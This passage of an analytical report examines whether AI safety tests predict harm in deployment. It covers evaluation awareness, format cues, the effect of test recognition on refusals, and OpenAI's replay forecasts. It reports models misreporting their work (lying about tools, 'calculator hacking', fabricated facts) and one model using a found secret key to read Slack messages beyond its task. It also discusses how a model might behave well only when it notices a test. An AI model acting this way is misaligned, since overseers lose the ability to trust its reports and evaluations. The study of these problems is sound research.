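In words, this is the average similarity among test prompts, plus the average similarity among real requests, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. Samples rarely give exactly zero even then, so researchers usually shuffle the texts between the groups many times and check whether the original grouping gives a larger value than the shuffled ones.

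A third method is to train a classifier to separate the two collections and then try it on new examples. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a random test prompt a higher "test" score than a random real request. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish them, and 1 means it ranks every pair correctly.

A high AUC can come from a trivial difference. If every test prompt ended with a full stop and no real request did, a classifier could reach an AUC of 1 by using only the last character. An AUC of 0.5 doesn't prove that tests and real requests are indistinguishable, because a better classifier might separate them.

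### AdvBench, HarmBench and ordinary requests

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. One comparison used neural embeddings and the other used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to distinctive ones.

| Average similarity | TF-IDF | Neural embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Within the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between the benchmarks and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

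The benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries. Any narrow collection gives a similar result when compared with a broad one, so this doesn't by itself show that the prompts are unrealistic. For example, five hundred real questions about pasta would also resemble each other much more than they resemble requests in general.

The size of this effect depends on how similar real requests are to each other, which Kaur doesn't report. The average cosine similarity between two collections can't exceed √(A × B), where A and B are the average similarities within each. If A is 0.18 for the benchmarks and B is 0.02 for real requests, the limit is 0.06, and Kaur's 0.057 is almost as high as possible. If B is 0.1, the limit is 0.13, and 0.057 suggests a real difference in content. The similarity scores therefore show that the benchmarks are narrow, but not that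 their prompts are unlike anything users write.

Kaur also used MMD and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both collections onto many random lines and measures how far the points of one would have to move to match the other. These distances ranged from 0.014 to 0.020 between the benchmarks and real traffic, and from 0.014 to 0.022 between AdvBench and HarmBench. The two benchmarks are therefore about as far from each other as from real traffic. Kaur concludes that they cover a narrow and partly redundant region of possible attacks. The distances don't support redundancy very well, since redundant benchmarks should be close together.

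The comparison is also little help in judging how closely benchmarks resemble real attacks, because LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly contains ordinary use. Kaur points out that a benchmark could be far from ordinary use and still be close to what real attackers send, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. The flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M could be a start, but most are sexual, so they would be a poor match for benchmarks full of hacking and fraud.

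### Asking models to spot the test

For safety testing, it matters more whether the model itself can tell a test from real use, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts. People did better overall, at about 0.92.

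*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 new transcripts. The 12 models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

Part of this success may come from the replies rather than the requests. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding conversations from each of the six. All six judged the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to look the most like real use. When the researchers kept only the user's first message and let each judge write its own reply, the order reversed, and the requests to Opus 4.5 looked the most like tests. A model can therefore get a high AUC partly because the replies in the test transcripts and the real ones were written by different models.

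Asking a model whether a conversation is a test may also make it suspicious. The AUC wouldn't change if suspicion rose equally for tests and real conversations, but suspicion might rise more for unusual real conversations. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted.

OpenAI had an advantage over these studies because it could use its own traffic. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's work on six kinds of test and in real conversations, and measured evaluation awareness in three ways:

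- A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and decided whether it came from a test or from real use.
- A monitor checked whether the model's written reasoning stated that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.
- Another monitor looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade the work.

| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
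|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming scenarios | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward hacking tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The scheming scenarios check whether a model secretly pursues its own aims, and the reward hacking tasks check whether it cheats to get a good score.

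The first two columns measure different things. GPT-5.2 could identify every reward hacking task as a test when asked, but it mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of its reasoning on those tasks. The rest of the time, it may not have considered whether it was being tested, or it may have recognized the test without writing that down.

The first column matters because, in the worst case, a model might behave carefully only when it thought it was in a test. If such a model were as good at spotting tests as GPT-5.2, it would be careful in almost every test but in only about 5% of real conversations. Its test scores would be almost useless for predicting its behavior in the other 95%. There is no evidence that GPT-5.2 behaves this way, but these tests would be bad at catching a model that did.

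When OpenAI replayed real conversations and had GPT-5.2 write a new final reply, the detector labelled 5.12% of the results as tests, almost the same share as for the original conversations. This was an easy case because GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies. A developer testing an unreleased model has to replay conversations with an older one. Li and colleagues found that differences between model families remained even after they replaced the last nine messages.

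Replaying agents' work is harder because another model has to simulate what the tools return. Williams and colleagues gave a GPT-5.4 judge pairs of real and simulated endings to coding sessions and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulator had the original session, the project's code, past tool results and read-only access to online services. Random guessing would give 50%, equivalent to an AUC of 0.5.

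### Format clues

Williams and colleagues read the detector's reasoning and found that it relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model informally or asking for help with school assignments, which often consist of test questions.

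Models weigh such clues differently. One task in EvalDetectBench was to make a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, and the prompt included a note that someone would grade the final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 called the request practical, reasoning that real work also gets reviewed.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested how much of models' apparent awareness of being tested is only recognition of a format. Devbunova used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Llama 3.1 8B. One probe learned to separate standard exam benchmarks from real chats of similar length, and Devbunova then tested it on other material.

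| Material | Labelled as a test |
|---|---|
| Exam benchmarks in their usual format | 98.8% |
| Real chats | 0% |
| Real chats rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0% |

Rewriting the chats in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout, not style. Other probes trained in a similar way could have the same problem. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate WildChat prompts from those in an honesty test in every model it examined, possibly because of the prompts' format.

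A second probe, trained on all four kinds of material, labelled only 7.2% of the rewritten chats as tests and 100% of the conversational test items. Devbunova takes this as a sign that the model represents the purpose of a prompt. But the test items and chats came from different datasets, and the probe's training included examples from all of them, so it might have learned to recognize the datasets instead.

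Models' explicit judgments also get worse when format stops being a clue. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models. The best AUC was 0.714 on conversations from the study by Needham and colleagues, but only 0.622 on Devbunova's material. Llama 3.1 8B's AUC fell from 0.644 to 0.491, slightly worse than guessing.

Removing these clues can require more than adding realistic details. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that in scenarios designed to tempt agents into misbehaving, their awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the surrounding story was. Removing the standing instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated this awareness.

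### Plain harmful requests

None of OpenAI's six kinds of test is a plain set of harmful requests like AdvBench. A request such as "Write a phishing email" has no answer options and mentions no file to save, so GPT-5.2's near-perfect results on the other tests may not apply to it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that many of the company's tests come from real traffic and aren't easy to tell from real requests. That is plausible, but Williams and colleagues didn't include the Challenging Prompts in their comparison, and a set of only difficult conversations might still look unusual to a model.

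The evidence on plain harmful requests is mixed. Both of Devbunova's probes labelled 0% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts as tests. The probes were trained only on exam questions, conversational exercises and chats, so this result shows that the harmful prompts don't resemble the test material in the training data, but a model might still recognize them as tests.

Li and colleagues asked each model about 20 StrongREJECT transcripts. Opus 4.6 labelled at least 19 of its 20 as tests on each of four questions. GPT-5.4's answers depended heavily on the question. When asked whether the likely motive was a practical task or measuring the model, it chose measurement for only 3 of 20. When asked whether a slightly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world, its answer counted as "test" for all 20. That question is a poor way to identify tests like StrongREJECT, because a slightly wrong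 answer to a real criminal might not hurt anyone either.

A model might label anything blatantly criminal as a test, so high rates of that label on StrongREJECT would be more informative alongside the rate for real harmful requests. The EvalDetectBench collection is a weak source for that comparison because its conversations from "real use" include 20 from Anthropic's red-team data, whose writers were deliberately trying to provoke bad answers.

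Some models mention testing when they reason about harmful requests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studied the open models QwQ-32B and OLMo 3 on prompt sets such as SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT. Depending on the model and the prompt set, the models stated in their reasoning that the request was a test 12.6–51.8% of the time. For OLMo 3, the rate was much higher after the last stage of training, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check. These rates come from two families of open models, but they show that a plain harmful request can be enough for a model to say it is being tested.

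### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The easiest way to study the effect is to tell a model it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) did this with four models in English and five Indian languages. A cue signalling a safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful prompts by 13.8 percentage points on average and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9 points.

An effect of that size could distort test results considerably. If a model complies with 10% of harmful prompts in a test it recognizes, and recognition lowers compliance by 13.8 points, it would comply with about 24% of the same prompts from users. The 13.8-point figure probably overstates the usual effect, because explicitly announcing a test gives a stronger clue than most test prompts do. The announcement might also make a model more careful just by bringing up safety.

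Nayan and colleagues' results support that second explanation. They gave 35 open models 200 HarmBench prompts with different introductions and had another model judge the replies. The models complied with 18.0% of the original prompts. Compliance fell to 13.2% with an introduction saying that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% with one saying that the situation was real. If signs of a test were the only thing making models more careful, the second introduction should have raised compliance. Any reminder that the answer has consequences may make them more cautious.

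A model may instead become less careful when it treats a test as hypothetical. In a separate experiment, Nayan and colleagues gave one small reasoning model 2,587 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. The model flatly refused 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* also warns that models may comply more readily with harmful prompts when there seem to be no real consequences.

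Compliance also varies with the kind of test a model's reasoning describes. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on FORTRESS, a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the user as testing its ability to follow instructions than when it described the user as testing its boundaries. A single rate that combines both kinds of awareness could hide two large effects in opposite directions. These are correlations, though, and a more dangerous prompt might lead the model both to reason about boundaries and to refuse.

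Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity directly. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. An Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that suppressing one internal signal of awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while other awareness signals and random changes had much smaller effects.

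These experiments seem to show that models behave well partly because they recognize tests, but the experimental change might also weaken caution directly. Feng and colleagues looked for this problem in QwQ-32B. They found the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between reasoning that mentioned a test and reasoning that didn't, then held each neuron at its average level from the reasoning that didn't. Mentions of testing almost disappeared, and refusals fell.

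Only 4–10% of the fall in refusals was due to the model no longer writing about testing, and refusals fell even in runs where it hadn't mentioned a test. The neurons also pushed the model towards refusing. When the researchers preserved that part of the neurons' output, about half of the lost refusals came back, while mentions of testing stayed rare. An experiment that suppresses awareness of testing and finds more harmful behaviour may therefore have partly disabled the model's refusals.

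Even if written statements about being tested play a small role, models may recognise tests without saying so. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in real use. They then replaced the parts of the main model's reasoning that mentioned testing until a monitor found none left. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and in a smaller model the remaining gap was 65.3 points. Because they trained the models to behave this way, the experiment doesn't show how common the behaviour is, but it does show that finding no mention of testing in a model's reasoning doesn't rule it out.

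For ordinary harmful content, a model's recognition that it is being tested probably distorts forecasts less than the choice of prompts does. The explicit cue would change the unsafe rate in the example above by a factor of about 2.4, while GPT-5.4's failure rate on the self-harm Challenging Prompts was about 350 times its rate in real traffic. Recognition is a bigger problem for tests of scheming, because a scheming model would have a reason to behave well whenever it noticed a test. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in more than a quarter of the scheming scenarios.

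## Whether test scores predict harm rates in use

OpenAI appears to be the only developer that has published a large comparison of its safety test scores with harm rates after release. Scores on its main set of difficult prompts correctly predicted whether a kind of harm would rise or fall in 16 of 27 cases, where chance would give 13 or 14. Replaying real conversations with the unreleased model predicted the direction correctly in 20 of the 27. For the newest model in the study, however, the replay's forecasts were only about as accurate as assuming that no rate would change.

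### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues studied GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the others. They forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour in four steps:

1. They took a random sample of user messages from conversations with GPT-5.2 and kept each conversation up to that message.
2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply.
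3. GPT-5 graders checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 of them forbidden content. The share of replies with each problem was the forecast.
4. After release, the same graders checked GPT-5.4's real replies from its second and third weeks of use.

They simulated only one reply per conversation, because early experiments with several turns didn't improve the estimates much.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair but hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all harmful replies, it will probably miss about half in both the replay and real use, and the forecast will still look accurate. The study therefore shows how well OpenAI can predict its graders' later counts. It also covers only consumer chats without attachments, so its results may not apply to API or business traffic.

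Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler forecasting methods. One used Challenging Prompts, the difficult real conversations that OpenAI relies on for system cards and launch decisions. These cover nine of the 11 kinds of forbidden content. The other method assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

### Up or down

A developer about to release a model will want to know whether each harm is likely to become more or less common. Nine categories and three changes of model gave 27 changes to predict. The table shows how many each method predicted correctly. The last two rows follow from the published results for each category.

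| Changes in production rate | Number | Challenging Prompts right | Replay right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 16 | 20 |
| Changes of at least 1.5 times | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| Smaller changes | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| All except extremism | 24 | 16 | 17 |

Guessing by coin flip would get 16 or more of the 27 results right about 22% of the time, and 20 or more about 1% of the time. These odds are rough because the same few models produced all 27 results.

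The replay's advantage came entirely from the large changes. That is partly a strength, since large changes matter most and some of the small ones were negligible. No method could be expected to predict the change in self-harm, for example, which went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

Most of the advantage also came from extremism. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both scored 0.0% unsafe on the extremism prompts, but the production rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. The replay correctly predicted a rise, but only from 0.8 to 1.3. The two earlier models also scored 0.0% on the test, so it could never predict a change, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a wrong answer. That is reasonable, because a developer relying on the test would have had no warning of a more than fivefold increase. But harder extremism prompts might fix this, and in the other eight categories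 the two methods predicted direction almost equally well.

For violent wrongdoing, which means helping with violent crime, the test and production rates moved in opposite directions between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The unsafe rate on the test, which uses hard cases, rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. A developer that delayed the release because of the test score would have kept a safer model from users, at least for this kind of harm.

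### Turning a test score into a rate

Unsafe rates on Challenging Prompts are far higher than production rates, so Williams and colleagues needed a way to convert one into the other. For each category, they plotted the three earlier models' unsafe rates against their production rates, took logarithms of both and fitted a straight line:

**log(production rate) = α × log(unsafe rate) + β**

If α is 1, halving the unsafe rate halves the forecast, but if α is 0.5, the unsafe rate has to fall by three-quarters to have the same effect. The researchers used the fitted line to predict GPT-5.4's production rate from its unsafe rate.

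The table compares these estimates with the replay's, the previous model's rates and the actual results. All rates are per 100,000 turns.

| Category | Unsafe rate on test, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Test-based estimate | Replay estimate | No change from GPT-5.2 | Actual GPT-5.4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
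| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% → 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

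The replay was closer than the test-based estimate in six of the nine categories. Even the previous model's rate was closer in five.

The largest proportional error outside extremism was for non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud. The three earlier models had unsafe rates of 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7% on the test and production rates of 31.0, 23.6 and 13.2 per 100,000. These figures give an α of about 0.8, so a lower unsafe rate means a lower forecast. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test. Since zero has no logarithm, Williams and colleagues counted this as half a failure, which gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, about one-sixteenth of the actual rate of 11.4. The forecast was also very sensitive to a single failure, which would have counted as one and a half and raised the forecast about 2.4 times, to 1.7. That would still have been far too low.

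For sexual content, the fitted line slopes downwards, so a higher unsafe rate on the test predicts a lower rate in production. This is because GPT-5.2 had the lowest test rate of the three earlier models but the highest production rate. GPT-5.4 had a higher test rate than GPT-5.2, so the estimate fell to 53.9, but the actual production rate rose to 110.2. Comparing the two models' test scores alone would have correctly suggested an increase. The line for violent wrongdoing also slopes downwards.

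Three points are too few to fit a reliable line. More releases would help if the test stayed the same, but scores for the same model can change from one system card to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists unsafe rates for non-violent wrongdoing of 1.0% for GPT-5.1 and 0.7% for GPT-5.2, while the study used 16.3% and 7.7% from the previous card. OpenAI says that scores for older models come from their latest versions and may vary slightly, but the two rates for GPT-5.1 differ sixteenfold.

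In the same card, GPT-5.2's unsafe rate is 7.3% for hate, up from 2.1%, and 5.2% for sexual content involving minors, up from 0.9%. With these scores, the test would have predicted that both harms would fall with GPT-5.4, but both rose. OpenAI didn't have the later scores when it released GPT-5.4, so the test is still counted as correct on 16 of 27 predictions. But two of those 16 might be wrong if the test were run again.

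Grading errors can also change a score. GPT-5.5's unsafe rate for hate was 13.2%, more than twice GPT-5.4's. OpenAI found that requests to translate hateful text had caused this score, and its policies allow such translations.

The test predicted which harms are most common better than it predicted their rates. Ranking the nine categories by GPT-5.4's unsafe rate on the test gives roughly the same order as ranking them by production rate, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. But the unsafe rate was about 60 times the production rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence, so no single factor would convert test rates to production rates for all categories.

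### Assuming nothing changes

The replay did not clearly beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast with a formula that penalizes predictions under which the actual result would be surprising. If *p* is the predicted rate and *q* the actual one, the penalty is

**−[q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]**

The replay had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. A test of whether the replay was better overall gave no evidence that it was (p = 0.66).

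This formula gives most weight to common problems. The replay predicted a rate of 127.2 per 100,000 for fabricated facts, while GPT-5.2's rate was 267.7 and the actual rate was 322.3. The replay lost about 70 times as much on this category as it gained on extremism. A developer who cares more about help for extremists than about fabricated facts could reasonably weight the categories differently.

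The replay looks no better when every category counts equally. Its median error, calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, was a factor of about 1.5, the same as for GPT-5.2's old rates. The replay came within a factor of two in 15 of the 20 categories, compared with 13 for the old rates.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A high correlation is easier to get here because some problems are about a hundred times as common as others and remain so from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the replay's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, compared with about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast.

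The replay came closer than the old rates to the rates after release in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. OpenAI emphasizes the first result because large changes matter most for a release decision. However, that result covers only categories where assuming no change was sure to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5, and the developer can't tell which categories those are until after release.

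The replay can still give developers a very useful warning that a problem will get worse, which assuming no change cannot do. GPT-5.2 lied about its tools 65 times per 100,000 turns. The replay predicted that the rate would about triple to 198.2 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 206.8. But the replay also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose by a fifth.

### A problem that was 21 times as common as predicted

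The replay's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model passes off arithmetic as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer forecast.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages and the model were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from chance or from how the replay ran the model. The way the replay ran the model explained most of the largest errors. If it had run the model exactly as ChatGPT does, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

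That is encouraging, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the systems that generated the replayed and real replies, and say they have since corrected it. They can only test whether the correction makes forecasts for a new model more accurate after later releases.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new problems. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI learned of it only after release. When the researchers later replayed older conversations with GPT-5.1 and had an automated system look for unfamiliar misbehaviour, the system found calculator hacking. But this is only one behaviour, it is fairly common, and the researchers already knew it existed.

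For GPT-5.4, OpenAI predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur more often than about 2.9 times per 100,000 turns. A search of about 700,000 real conversations found none. This result assumes that the search would detect any new problem that appears at least ten times. For now, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

Rates that change after release would be hard to predict even with a perfect replay. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers think replaying only the most recent conversations might help.

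### Forecasts revised after release

Researchers often register predictions publicly before seeing the results so that they can't adjust the predictions to fit. Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

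They found two mistakes. They had calculated the estimates from Challenging Prompts incorrectly, and fixing this improved them. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was.

The table shows how strong the evidence for the replay was at each stage. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as favourable to the replay as the one observed if the replay were no better than the alternative.

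| Version | p-value against no change | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before seeing results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

To calculate the final 0.047, they took the difference between the two methods' penalties in each of the nine categories and reversed the signs of these differences in all 512 possible combinations. In 24 of them, the result favoured the replay at least as much as the real result did, and 24 divided by 512 is about 0.047.

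That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers say it doesn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The corrections seem honest, since both made the researchers' own method look worse. The replay is probably better than Challenging Prompts at estimating rates, but the evidence from forecasts made before the model's release is weak and concerns a single model.

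### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers, who can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, can replay the public WildChat dataset instead. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The estimated rates of misbehaviour were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent ChatGPT traffic. When two models were compared on one kind of misbehaviour, the model with the lower WildChat estimate did have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

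This is a surprisingly good result for conversations that were two to three years old and came from unusual users. It is also more useful to outsiders than the comparison with ChatGPT traffic suggests, because outsiders usually don't know the previous model's production rates and so can't use them to predict the new model's. An estimate within a factor of two or three can at least distinguish a problem that affects one reply in 1,000 from one that affects one in 100,000.

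In their companion study, Sheahan and Carroll added GPT-5 and OpenAI's older o3. They ranked the five models within each category by WildChat rate and by production rate. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, so the WildChat replay reflects real differences between models as well as between categories. For example, the replay produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although no WildChat conversation from 2023 or 2024 could have contained the behaviour.

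The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. But they also report an average error of 3.6 times across eight kinds of misleading conduct that include all six, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. Perhaps they averaged the errors in different ways, and a few very large errors account for most of the first figure. It is still plausible that the forecasts were worse for these six categories, because WildChat contains mostly short text chats and no long tasks with tools.

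Outsiders face two further obstacles. They usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which the graders used to judge whether the model was misleading someone. In the main study, hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misleading conduct from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll also ran the models with the safety systems ChatGPT uses, so a researcher who uses the API may get different replies.

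Williams and colleagues caution that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models particularly well because it consists of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. Checking this would require other developers to compare WildChat forecasts with their own production rates, which the two OpenAI teams encourage.

### Agreement with an artificial test

Sheahan and Carroll also compared a WildChat replay with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented multi-turn conversations. Petri's scenarios are designed to elicit serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or undermining human oversight, and have little in common with most WildChat conversations.

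The researchers had 15 models from four developers each reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 judged whether anything was wrong with each reply, without a fixed list of problems to look for. For 11 of the models, the researchers could compare the results with Petri scores that the alignment researcher Jan Leike had published in a chart. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs.

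Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them:

- Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave well or badly, which also shows up when the stakes are high.
- Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as making things up or agreeing too readily. Both methods would then be measuring general quality, and neither ranking would say much about rare, serious misbehaviour.

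The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, because common failures will dominate almost any average. One could test it by recalculating Petri's scores using only the most serious failures and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

Much of the agreement could also come from general improvement over time. Scores on both measures followed similar trends across successive models. If each new generation does better on almost any safety test, two quite different tests will rank old and new models in the same order. Comparing models released in the same month would be more informative.

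The 0.973 figure is weak evidence that either test predicts harm in use, because it compares two sets of test scores and the researchers had no production rates for other companies' models. They also had to infer some model names in Leike's chart from release dates. Which OpenAI model was used as the judge seems to matter little, since the order of the 15 models hardly changed when o3 replaced the original judge. However, both judges might be biased towards OpenAI's models in the same way.

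### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has used replays for several models since GPT-5.4, but few published checks compare the forecasts with what happened later. In April 2026, OpenAI still called the method experimental and warned of significant biases in some estimates. In the GPT-5.5 card, it forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 turns would break its rules on harassment.

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed its replay system too much to fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts. The new card forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the earlier figure for GPT-5.5, although OpenAI expected the two models to produce about the same amount of forbidden content overall. Anyone comparing the two cards could easily mistake this change in measurement for a large improvement in safety.

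To avoid this problem, OpenAI replayed the same traffic with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the results. If the replay underestimates a problem by half for both models, the ratio between them will still be right. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and that harmful replies about mental health would fall by about 40%. OpenAI used a lenient test of statistical significance and didn't adjust for checking many categories at once, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance.

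The results on Challenging Prompts differed from the replay's. On these prompts, the GPT-5.6 models did about as well as earlier models except on gore, where Sol showed no significant change in the replay. The card gives no production rates for GPT-5.6 that could show which method was right.

OpenAI checked one forecast about agents. It replayed coding tasks from its own staff and predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data in cloud storage without permission or switching off monitoring, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then monitored staff as they began using the model and found increases of similar size. This is useful support for the method in a setting that is difficult to simulate, but it comes from one company's employees, who use agents differently from most customers.

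For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, so it may have behaved better than it would in real use. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags when tasks in which either model mentioned a test were excluded, but a model can also recognize a test without mentioning it.

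Tests designed to provoke misbehaviour suggested a larger improvement. In one, the model had to solve extremely hard hacking problems while an easier but forbidden target was within reach. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. In the replay, however, Astra sometimes overstepped its limits during routine work. In one case, when asked to look into duplicate notifications, it found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. Flags for searching for credentials were more common with Astra than with Sol, even though serious flags fell by about half.

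The forecasts in the Astra card cover only coding work within OpenAI, not ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, has a section on Challenging Prompts in its model safety chapter but no forecast of production rates. The published figures on forbidden content in these models therefore come mainly from difficult prompts.
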